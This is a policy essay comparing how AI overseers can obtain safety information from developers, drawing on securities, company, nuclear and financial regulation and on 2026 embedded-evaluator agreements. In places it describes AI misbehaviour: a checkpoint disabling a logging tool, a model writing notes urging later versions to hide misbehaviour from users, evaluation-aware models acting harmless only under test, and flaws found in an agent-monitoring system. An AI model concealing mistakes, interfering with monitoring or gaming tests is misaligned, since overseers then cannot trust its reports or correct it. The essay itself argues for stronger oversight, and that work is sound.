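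But Kircher tried to use access on request as an excuse, and he lost. He said that the facts were in the company's books, that he had answered every question truthfully, and that it was not his responsibility if the lawyers didn't know enough to ask the right ones. The judge found that Kircher had withheld information, and added that telling the lawyers everything would not have excused him, because he knew that parts of the prospectus were untrue. Section 11 holds investigators liable for failing to check and insiders liable for what they knew, so it does not support a rule that excuses a developer because nobody asked.

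*Recent Developments Under Securities Regulations in the United States*, a comment in the *Alberta Law Review*, reported that lawyers, accountants and underwriters responded to the decision with more intensive examinations, which raised the cost of public financing.

### The company auditor's right to demand answers

In British company law, *Companies Act 2006, Section 499* (2006) gives an auditor a right of access "at all times" to a company's books, accounts and vouchers. The auditor may also require whatever information or explanations "he thinks necessary" from any officer or employee, from the company's UK subsidiaries and their staff and auditors, and from people who held these positions at the time in question. Only material covered by legal privilege is exempt. The auditor decides what is necessary, a point the Illinois AI law leaves open.

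Section 501 (*Auditor's rights to information*) sets the penalties. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor a materially misleading, false or deceptive answer can go to prison for up to two years. Failing to answer without delay is a minor offence punishable by a fine, unless answering wasn't reasonably practicable. A person therefore can't simply stay silent under this Act, which settles the question *Laidlaw* left open. An auditor who still doesn't get the necessary information must say so in the audit report, according to the explanatory notes to *Companies Act 2006, Sections 498 to 502* (2006).

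These rights have proved hard to enforce. Osborne Clarke's *Business crime* (2016), a law firm's briefing, describes a failed prosecution of the camera maker Olympus, which had admitted hiding losses for 13 years. British prosecutors could not extradite the directors from Japan, so they charged Olympus and its UK subsidiary Gyrus with misleading Gyrus's auditor. The courts held that the offence applies only to the people and firms whom the auditor may question under section 499, a list that leaves out the audited company itself. Prosecutors dropped the case in November 2015. ICAEW's *Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors*, an opinion article on the accountancy body's website, says these sections are almost never enforced successfully. An AI law that copied these sections would need to make the developer liable as well as its staff.

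Internal auditors get still wider access. They work for the company or under contract to it, and report to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, write that the role is designed to give them unrestricted access to internal information. Unlike the British auditor's right to the books, this covers systems, controls and decisions unrelated to the accounts. A supporter of access on request can accept the comparison and still oppose giving outsiders the same access, since an internal auditor doesn't work for rival developers and the company can discipline one who leaks. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that access to technical information improves the audit but increases the security risk. An outside overseer could get part of the benefit by requesting the internal auditors' reports.

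### A model request list for AI developers

Gomez and colleagues sort the information an internal auditor might need into structural, procedural, operational and technical kinds. An outside overseer can use the same four kinds to organise a standing request list, which the developer answers at every audit. METR has already put a checklist of assurances to a developer. The list below is illustrative, and several items come from the failures at BarChris.

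| Kind | Request | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The safety policies in force since the last audit, with every exception that a manager approved | Exceptions show where policy and practice differ |
| Procedural | An index of all safety tests that staff planned, ran or abandoned, with the model version and date | The overseer can choose which results to read and spot gaps |
| Procedural | Minutes of the meetings that approved each release, or the notes if nobody wrote minutes | Kircher's notes held what his answers left out |
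| Operational | Incident records and safety concerns that staff raised, including those the company closed | A closed concern may still matter |
| Operational | Interviews with staff whom the overseer picks from the test index | The company doesn't choose the witnesses |
| Technical | Raw outputs from tests that the overseer picks | Summaries can be wrong or selective |
| Technical | Every change to training made in response to unwanted behaviour, with the checkpoint that showed it | This reveals repairs that the final model may hide |
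| Open | "What else do you know that would change our conclusion?" | The overseer can't list every danger |
| Open | "Whom did you ask, and which records did you search, to answer these questions?" | A "no" means little if nobody looked |
| Update | Any answer that has changed by the date of the audit report | Statements in BarChris's January prospectus were out of date by May |

A named executive should put the open questions to the head of each team that trains or tests models, then answer them in writing. The developer should also have to mark each request as answered, partly answered or refused, so that the overseer can report the gaps.

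### Asking about what nobody suspects

An auditor can ask a broad question without suspecting any particular danger. This is the reply to the objection that overseers can't ask about dangers they have never thought of, which may include the most worrying facts about a new model. In the invented case, the auditor had no idea that an earlier checkpoint had switched off a logging tool, but it could still have asked what else would change its conclusion. If a manager who had read the two-page note and understood its importance answered "nothing", that answer would be false, whereas without the question the manager would only have kept quiet.

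Access on request works best where the law punishes bad answers, as the Companies Act and the EU's AI Act do, and as California's ban on misleading statements might. Where the right to ask comes only from a contract, the overseer may have little remedy beyond suing or withdrawing.

Even with penalties, a developer answering the open question has to judge what matters to somebody else. The manager might sincerely believe that a repaired fault could not change an auditor's view of the final model, and so answer "nothing" by mistake. The request for every change to training made in response to unwanted behaviour is safer, because the answer is a matter of fact. It would cover the note even if the manager thought it trivial and the auditor had never considered logging tools. Overseers can therefore learn much that they don't suspect by requesting whole categories of records, provided that the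 company kept them.

The person answering may also not know the answer. When Kircher asked BarChris's controller, Trilling, for information, Trilling got it wrong at least once. The British offence requires knowledge or recklessness, so an executive who had made proper inquiries and never heard of the note would not be guilty. Consulting every team reduces the risk of a wrong answer, but it can't uncover a finding that someone forgot or never passed on.

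A determined liar will lie even when asked directly. Ballard asked Kircher about loans and repossessed alleys, and Kircher gave false answers. The threat of punishment may deter some people from lying, but an overseer dealing with someone who isn't deterred still needs the records and has to choose which ones to open.

As questions get broader, access on request becomes more like a duty to disclose, and a developer that fears a penalty may again send far too much. Supporters can reply that the overseer still sets the date and the subject, and that most of the requests are still specific enough to check. But the overseer relies on the developer to volunteer any facts that the specific requests don't cover, and for those facts the request is only a formality.

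## The case for a duty to disclose

A duty to disclose would legally require the developer to answer "What else do you know?" before anyone asks, so an overseer would not have to end every request list with that question. The main argument for it is that the developer learns about a problem first and can easily report it. In the invented case, the developer could send an auditor the safety team's two-page note about the logging tool in minutes. An auditor who had to find the note would need to ask for the right category of records, receive an honest index and pick the note out of it.

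An overseer also can't request what it doesn't know exists. Even a good request list, which covers whole categories of records, is based on dangers and documents its author already knows about. A result that surprises the developer's own staff may fit none of those categories, but under a duty to disclose, the developer would still have to report it if it is important.

Requests also follow the overseer's schedule. An Illinois auditor will review a developer once a year, and the developer may train and release several models between reviews. A duty to disclose can take effect on the day the developer discovers a problem.

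Finally, under a duty to disclose, staying silent is itself a breach. If a manager decides not to mention the note, an engineer who disagrees can point to the law.

### The geological fault at North Anna

American nuclear regulators adopted such a rule after a dispute about a geological fault. In the late 1960s the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) applied to build four reactors at North Anna, in rural Virginia. Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975) reports that a local geology professor told the company's resident engineer in 1970 that there was serious faulting at the site. The engineer didn't understand why this mattered and didn't tell his superiors. In April 1973, about a week after starting its own study of the fault, VEPCO issued a safety report stating that faulting there was "neither known nor is it suspected". That August a citizens' group accused the company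 of hiding the fault, and investigators confirmed that it ran through the excavations for all four reactors.

The Atomic Energy Act let regulators punish a "material false statement" by an applicant. VEPCO argued that it had believed its statements. In 1975 a licensing board within the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, accepted that it had but held that this was no defence. The board also treated the company as knowing what its employees had learned. Otherwise, it reasoned, a company could escape responsibility whenever its staff or contractors failed to pass on important information. The same reasoning could be used to treat an AI developer as knowing what one of its safety teams knows.

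The board found 12 false statements and fined VEPCO $60,000. The full Commission later cut the count to seven and the fine to $32,500 but kept the strict reading of the Act. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that reading in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). A company could make a material false statement by staying silent on an issue of major importance to a licensing decision, and it did not have to know that its statements were false. Information was material if a reasonable member of the regulator's staff should consider it in doing his job.

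Regulators decided in June 1974 that the fault was inactive, and the licensing board gave this as one reason for not suspending the construction permits. The Environmental Law Reporter objected that the regulator needs to make its own early assessment, whatever it concludes. The same argument applies to an AI developer that fixes a flaw and considers the matter closed, because even if the fix worked, the overseer had no chance to judge it.

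The North Anna case is stronger evidence that such a rule can survive in court than that it makes companies candid. VEPCO had already invested about $600 million in the site, so the fine was trivial by comparison. Judging by the opinions, the regulator's own staff also seems to have been slow to tell the Commission about the geological problems, and a duty on the company would not have fixed that.

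### What the NRC kept in 1987

In 1987, the NRC turned the North Anna decision into a regulation, *Completeness and accuracy of information* (10 CFR 50.9). Under paragraph (a), the information that a licensee gives the NRC, or must keep for it, has to be complete and accurate in all material respects. Under paragraph (b), a licensee that identifies information as having a significant implication for public health and safety must notify the NRC within two working days, even if nobody asked.

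Paragraph (b) is narrower than the North Anna decision, because a licensee breaks it only by withholding information that the licensee itself has identified as significant. Several commenters had objected that "significant" was vague and that cautious companies would flood the NRC with reports. The NRC replied in the notice explaining the rule, which is attached to *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987), a memo from the Commission's secretary. It said that companies would have to report only what they had recognised as significant themselves. They would not have to predict what the regulator would consider material, a test the NRC admitted was "arguably vague". The rule also covered only information that no other reporting rule required, which should further limit the number of reports. These replies were predictions, since the notice came out before anyone had used the rule.

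If companies have to report only the information they recognise as significant, they have a reason to avoid recognising it. VEPCO's engineer didn't see the significance of the professor's warning, so keeping quiet about it would probably not have broken paragraph (b). The company would still have been liable under paragraph (a) once it issued a safety report that denied any faulting. But a fact that never bears on a required document could go unreported for as long as nobody admitted that it mattered.

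The NRC had two ways to limit this problem. First, it could use objective signs to show that a company had recognised a fact's importance, even if its managers later denied it. In the invented case, the engineers' repairs would be such a sign. Second, a company couldn't always protect itself by not looking, because the enforcement policy attached to Chilk's memo treated failing to carry out a required review as a violation in itself if a proper review would have led to a report under Part 21, a separate NRC reporting rule.

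The NRC also stopped using the label "material false statement" for innocent errors. Most people hear it as an accusation of lying, and the NRC thought that fear of the label might make people hold information back. A few commenters wanted to keep the label because they expected its stigma to make companies work harder to avoid it. The NRC kept its full range of penalties for incomplete information and reserved the label for egregious cases. Under an AI law, regulators could likewise penalize a company for an omission without accusing it of lying.

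The regulation applies to licensees and applicants, but much of what regulators read comes from suppliers. According to RadWaste Monitor, a trade newsletter, a petitioner named Lieberman complained that companies submitting technical reports for NRC approval were liable only for deliberate errors. An AI law that covered only developers would leave a similar gap if an outside firm prepared the training data or ran the tests.

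The NRC is now revising many of its regulations under a presidential order of May 2025. Its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists several proposals that affect Part 50, which contains this rule. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave February and March 2027 as the expected dates for the main reactor changes.

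### What a regulator would expect to know

British financial regulation imposes a broader duty, which doesn't depend on what the company recognised. Principle 11 of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires a financial firm to be open and cooperative with its regulators, and to disclose to the FCA anything about itself "of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice". For example, the FCA's Handbook requires a firm to tell the FCA immediately about anything that could seriously damage the firm's reputation or have serious financial consequences for other firms.

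In 2010 the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, fined Goldman Sachs International £17.5 million for breaking this and two other principles. American regulators had been investigating a mortgage-linked investment that the bank had sold, and an employee involved in it had since moved to London. Goldman did not tell the Authority about the investigation. The Authority accepted that the bank had not meant to hide anything, but blamed poor internal systems, because staff who knew about the investigation had not properly informed the London compliance department.

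A duty of this kind makes the company responsible for moving information internally as well as for sending it out. An AI developer under the same rule would need a way for its training teams to report odd results to the staff who deal with overseers. If the developer failed to disclose something because it didn't realise overseers would want to know, it would be excused only if that ignorance was reasonable.

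### How important is material?

Critics say that "material" is too vague for AI, where nobody has long experience of which findings matter. Investors face a version of the same problem, and American courts have developed tests for deciding what is material.

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact left out of a document for shareholders is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The fact need not have changed the vote, but it must have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. A lower court had asked only whether a shareholder *might* consider the fact important. The Supreme Court raised the threshold because it worried that companies afraid of liability would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

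To use this test for AI, a lawmaker would replace the reasonable investor with a reasonable overseer and would have to say how expert that overseer is. The citizens' group at North Anna wanted the licensing board to ask what an ordinary citizen would consider important, but the board asked what a technical expert would. The expert standard seems better for AI as well, because much of the relevant information, such as a change to the scoring used in training, would mean little to most people.

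Even a small chance of a very large event can be material. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had publicly denied that it was negotiating a merger when it was. The Supreme Court said that whether uncertain merger talks are material depends on the probability of the event and its magnitude.

Suppose a test suggests that a new model could help an intruder disable a large part of a power grid, causing $100 billion in damage. After the test, the developer raises its estimate of the probability of such an attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the damage, rises from $1 million to $100 million. The same model has a billing fault that is 90 percent likely to cost customers $2 million, for an expected loss of $1.8 million. The grid finding is much more important, even though the attack will almost certainly not happen.

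The weakness is that the developer supplies the probability. If its staff believe the chance of an attack is still one in a million, the expected loss is $100,000 and the billing fault looks more important. Two competent people could easily disagree that much about something that has never happened. A law could avoid most of this problem by requiring developers to report any credible evidence of a sufficiently severe harm and leaving the overseer to estimate how likely the harm is. Developers would then report more false alarms about catastrophes, but they wouldn't have to report every minor fault.

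### Half-truths and silence

A law that only bans misleading statements leaves a gap, as the US Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) shows. Macquarie owned terminals that stored products including high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the United Nations shipping agency adopted a rule that would sharply limit the sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020. According to Moab, an investor, the company did not discuss the rule in its public filings. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that its customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell about 41 percent.

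Moab sued for fraud under the securities regulators' Rule 10b-5(b), arguing that another regulation had required Macquarie to disclose known trends that could affect its business. The Supreme Court held unanimously that failing to disclose such information can support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes something the company did say misleading. It distinguished a *half-truth*, a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, from a *pure omission*, in which the company says nothing on the subject. A child who ate a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, and commits a pure omission if he never mentions the cake.

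The difference between a half-truth and a pure omission could decide whether a developer has to mention the note about the logging tool. If its public report said the model had passed every test of whether it interferes with monitoring, that might be a half-truth, because readers could conclude that no version had failed. If the report didn't discuss monitoring, leaving out the note would be a pure omission. California's ban on misleading statements could cover the first report but not the second.

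*Macquarie* doesn't prevent lawmakers from punishing silence. The Court pointed out that Section 11, the provision in the BarChris case, does create liability for leaving required facts out of a registration statement. Securities regulators can also still enforce their disclosure rules. But an AI law meant to cover omissions should mention them explicitly. In the 1970s the NRC persuaded a court that "false statement" included silence. American judges are now less likely to accept an agency's generous reading of a statute, since the Supreme Court told them in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) to interpret statutes for themselves.

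| Rule | What the company must disclose | Is silence alone a breach? | Does an honest mistake excuse the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Anna decision | What a reasonable member of the regulator's staff should consider | Yes, on issues of major importance | No |
| 10 CFR 50.9(b) | What the company itself has identified as significant | Yes | Yes, if it had not identified the information as significant |
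| FCA Principle 11 | What the regulator would reasonably expect to know | Yes | Not if poor internal systems caused the mistake |
| Rule 10b-5(b) | What readers need so that the company's statements don't mislead them | No | Usually, because the investor must prove intent or recklessness |

The NRC made its duty easier to follow by relying on the company's own judgement, but this protects companies that judge badly. The FCA's test avoids that problem but provides less certainty. For AI, the FCA's version looks stronger, provided the law also lists the most important things developers must always report. Developers could follow the list in ordinary cases, and the general duty would cover surprises.

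### Proposals for AI developers

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) offer such a list in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. They sort safety information into three categories, each with its own recipients. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, which would have to report under the scheme.

| Category | Examples | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Upcoming training runs, training data, reward functions and uses of the model | Government only |
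| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous abilities | Government, other participating developers and independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring and internal procedures, including those that failed | Government, other participating developers and independent experts |

The note about the logging tool would fit fairly easily into the second category, as the result of a safety test. Nobody would have to decide first whether a repaired fault was material. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. Those reports could describe a dangerous incident without revealing how the company had trained the model. They could also leave out the company's name, although the government would normally know it.

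Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is a safeguard, but it also makes the model more capable, so it isn't clear whether rivals should hear about it. They also leave open when developers should report. Their scheme could start as voluntary. If it became law, they suggest pairing penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting with protection from liability that arises from taking part. They warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from rigorous testing.

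Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a lighter duty, mostly to the public. The largest developers would publish a framework for managing severe risks and certify that they were following it. With each model they released, they would publish a system card, a document summarising the model's tests, results and safeguards. It would be illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its framework. Anthropic wanted enforcement to focus on "purposeful misconduct", and argued that a clear offence would also trigger existing whistleblower protections.

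Anthropic would have to obey this law itself, so its preference for a light one is not surprising. It argues that methods for testing models become outdated within months and that rigid standards would too. But the proposal would do little about pure omissions. A system card could honestly summarise the tests of the released model without mentioning a checkpoint that failed. VEPCO believed what it told regulators, so it would not have been guilty of purposeful misconduct either.

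The FRONTIER Act bill requires the licensed verifier's lead assessor to certify that nothing material is missing from the report, yet it lets the verifier see the developer's records only on request. The assessor could therefore certify a report as complete when only the developer knew the most important fact missing from it.

All of these duties assume that somebody wrote the information down. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues for extensive documentation, starting before training and including unexpected behaviour that appears during it. The paper draws on research that found "strategic overlooking" in Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, meaning that organisations followed formal procedures while ignoring uncomfortable facts. It therefore says developers should record how they dealt with safety problems and why they accepted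 particular risks, not just that they completed each required step.

Kierans and colleagues think American negligence law may already push developers in this direction. In a 1932 case, a court faulted the owners of a tugboat for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats didn't carry one. Similarly, a court might find a developer negligent for falling short of a voluntary safety standard that its competitors also ignored. The argument is plausible, but a negligence claim normally comes after someone has suffered harm, so overseers can't rely on one to get information before a model's release.

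They also claim that good records save developers money by reducing their exposure to lawsuits. Their evidence comes mainly from other industries, including interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers about nuclear security, and may not apply to AI. Detailed records can help a company prove it was careful, but they can also give plaintiffs their best evidence. A developer that expects to be sued may prefer its safety teams to report bad results orally rather than in writing, so a duty to disclose needs to be paired with a duty to keep records.

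## The case for evaluators working inside the company

With access on request, the overseer has to think of the right category of records to ask for, while a duty to disclose depends on the developer's staff noticing that a result is important and passing it on. Under either system, a finding that nobody recognises as important stays in the company's files. People who want evaluators inside the company argue that an outsider who can read those files may notice what the staff have missed or got used to.

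They also distrust what developers hand over because even an honest developer has to select it. In the invented case, the engineers who repaired the scoring had good reason to think the matter was closed. An embedded evaluator could read the two-page note alongside the record of the repair, ask one of the engineers about it that day, and run the old checkpoint the next day. An auditor who relies on requests would have to send a new one at each step.

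Working inside the company also lets evaluators start earlier. Until recently, companies called in outside reviewers only after post-training and shortly before release, according to *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, an article on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid. Reviewers who arrive that late can't see bad behaviour develop during training, and they may learn little about a model that the company is already using internally. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started writing notes to later versions of itself during training, telling them to conceal mistakes and misbehaviour from users. OpenAI published this finding itself, so the case isn't evidence that the company hid the problem, but a reviewer who saw only the finished model could easily have missed it.

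Tests of a finished model are also less informative if the model can distinguish a test from real use. Apollo Research (2026) calls this ability evaluation awareness and warns that a deceptive model with it could look harmless in tests and behave differently afterwards. Training records can help evaluators interpret test results. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, has pointed out that a model may do well on a test of whether it resists being switched off because its developer trained it to do well on that test. Only someone who sees the training data and logs can tell whether this happened. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees, covering all useful data, logs and documentation, even where a developer would rather hide something unfavourable.

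TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers, including those at Apollo, think permanent outside observers could have prevented the Hugging Face breach. That is hard to assess, because the observers would have had to be watching the right test at the right moment. Somebody would also have had to act on their warning, since standing access lets evaluators see a problem but doesn't give them the power to stop it.

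### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors full-time at American nuclear power plants. Its regulation 10 CFR 50.70 requires a plant's owner to open its records, premises and activities to inspection and to give the inspectors rent-free offices. After showing identification, a resident inspector gets immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's, subject to the plant's security and radiation rules. The plant's staff may not warn each other that an inspector is around unless the inspector asks them to. Another rule, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids the owner to punish employees for giving the NRC information about possible violations.

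"Access like an employee's" is therefore a workable legal standard, at least for physical plants. But a resident inspector works for the government, so the plant's owner can't pick a friendlier one or let the contract lapse. Inspectors can also check what they see against detailed licence conditions, while AI developers face few comparable requirements. Familiarity is still a risk, and the NRC has long limited how many years an inspector may stay at one plant.

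The NRC uses resident inspectors alongside the disclosure rule it adopted after North Anna. An inspector can't see everything that happens at a plant, and some of what the owner knows about it comes from suppliers or head office.

### What the companies promised and what evaluators asked for

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same on 12 September, calling it "employee-like access". Reuters reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

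On 18 September an association of evaluators set out what it thought such pledges should mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
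3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and evidence, and describe the access they had. The company may redact only to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a time limit. Evaluators should also be able to speak to its board directly.
4. The company should not retaliate over unflattering findings, through lawsuits or otherwise, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such a dispute.
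5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

The fifth condition makes the pledges much more precise. Employees don't all see the same things, and a recruiter's access would be little use to an evaluator. The Forum compares evaluators with senior staff who do similar risk assessments, and includes access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces, as well as candid one-to-one conversations.

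More than 100 people initially signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories run or work for organisations that could do the evaluating, so they have an interest in generous terms for evaluators. But the letter describes embedded evaluation as a supplement to public transparency and wider access for researchers.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the large consulting firm Accenture, fits the first condition poorly. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and it and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Faculty's evaluators may still be rigorous, but if they embarrassed Anthropic, Accenture could lose the joint business as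 well as the evaluation contract, which is the kind of pressure the Forum wanted to exclude.

Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. It acknowledges that there are no settled standards for access, reporting or funding, and it has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. When Anthropic named Faculty, it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

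### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, around the time California's attorney general sued the company over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord. The table combines ITPro's account with the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

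| Organisation | What it will examine | Materials and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and some staff; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, then the system that monitors models | For the first assessment, checkpoints, records of the model's attempts in training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that run |
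| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended after post-training, and what those tests miss | Not set out in either account |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to help monitor and debug them | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo organises its work around four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI's controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News, Apollo can see the code and datasets relevant to these claims, the results of training runs with the model's reasoning and rewards where available, and answers from intermediate checkpoints.

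Most of this is material that evaluators seldom get. SecureBio had four business days with a finished model, whereas Apollo has four months with records from training. In the invented case, Apollo would have a good chance of finding the note about the logging tool if the model were among those selected, because OpenAI would give it records of changes to training, which should include the repair.

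But the agreement gives Apollo less access than an employee has. A safety researcher at OpenAI who hears about an odd result in a neighbouring project can usually ask about it. Apollo's access is limited to the agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, though it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. METR has more freedom to set its own priorities and to keep changing its searches and experiments, but its scope is narrower, since its first assessment covers a single training run.

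Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, saying that the assessors have very narrow scopes. She said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly.

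OpenAI describes the same terms as generous. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work there, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz, writing on 28 November, was pleased with the choice of evaluators and thought the agreements might well satisfy the White House Accord, but not Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

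Judging by the published terms, Mowshowitz is right about the pledge. OpenAI offers access to "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, in proportion to what each evaluation needs. Most people would expect more from Altman's phrase. OpenAI can reasonably call this a first phase, but that defence will last only if it widens the access.

Evaluators can find a lot even when their access is restricted. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting safeguards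 in use. METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. The pilot is some of the best evidence so far for putting evaluators inside the company, because OpenAI could hardly have disclosed weaknesses it had not found. But it was a single short exercise on one system, run by people OpenAI chose to invite.

### Conversations with staff

Supporters of embedding evaluators value informal conversation because employees know things that aren't written down. An engineer may remember that a team abandoned a test when the early results looked bad, or suspect that a repair only moved the problem elsewhere. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. They can also tell an evaluator which files to read first.

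Apollo may speak to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, although it can suggest candidates. If anyone else at the company approaches its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to further employees, which helps an evaluator who already knows whom it wants to interview. This is less useful to an engineer with a concern, because the company may not have thought to authorise that engineer and must be told before the conversation takes place. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, an employee can walk into the resident inspector's office.

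Publishing what staff say is even harder. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule sensibly guards against relying on one engineer, who may misremember or know only part of what happened. A formal statement also puts the company's name to the fact, and a false one about catastrophic risk might break California's ban on misleading statements. But the rule lets OpenAI keep a true and damaging fact out of a report if no record of it exists and Apollo can't reproduce it. Suppose the safety team in the invented case had mentioned its finding only aloud, and the company had since deleted the checkpoint. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm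 something, and how much readers learned would depend on how precisely Apollo could describe the missing statement.

Employees may also worry about what happens to those who talk. Between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI fired three safety employees: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research in their August investigation. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Balesni and Korbak both link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He also wrote that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote that someone told him he was fired for the way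 he communicated with METR, but that he was given no details and nothing in writing.

Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once had access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with the press, a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations the three had made in a letter to the company, including continued work with outside researchers.

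The public accounts don't show what information the three mishandled, if any, which policies applied to conversations with METR, or whether OpenAI tolerated similar conduct by others. METR declined to comment. Korbak and Balesni have an interest in describing their dismissals as retaliation, and OpenAI has an interest in describing them as routine discipline. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was one of the four organisations it signed in November.

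The dismissals could discourage staff from talking even if OpenAI's account is true. Employees who don't know what they may say will tend to say less than the rules allow, and the three said their former colleagues were already doing this. A developer could reduce the problem by stating in writing what staff may tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to discipline anyone who follows those rules. The Forum's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who help them.

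### Leaks, trade secrets and control over the report

Developers have serious reasons for limiting outsiders' access. Reuters reported in October that AI companies feared embedded staff could pass proprietary information to rivals. An evaluator who spends months with a research team will probably learn which ideas failed, and knowing that could save a competitor a lot of money.

Every extra person with access also gives a thief or a foreign intelligence service another target. Evaluators recognize this in their own work. Apollo Research's published norms include the principle of least privilege, that as few people as practical should hold sensitive information. An AI developer that follows the same principle will hesitate to give six visitors the same access as senior staff.

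The companies and evaluators have discussed two precautions, according to Reuters. One is to have company employees observe the embedded teams. This may deter theft, but staff will speak less freely with a colleague listening. The other is to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A large evaluator could comply by keeping separate teams if the rule applied only to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, developers would quickly run out of available evaluators, because only a few dozen such organisations exist. METR, for example, was examining Anthropic's incidents the same autumn it agreed to assess OpenAI's models.

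Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an evaluator may also need to keep its test questions secret from the developer, since a test loses its value once a developer can train a model on it. This may be difficult for an evaluator who works on the developer's machines, as METR and Redwood did.

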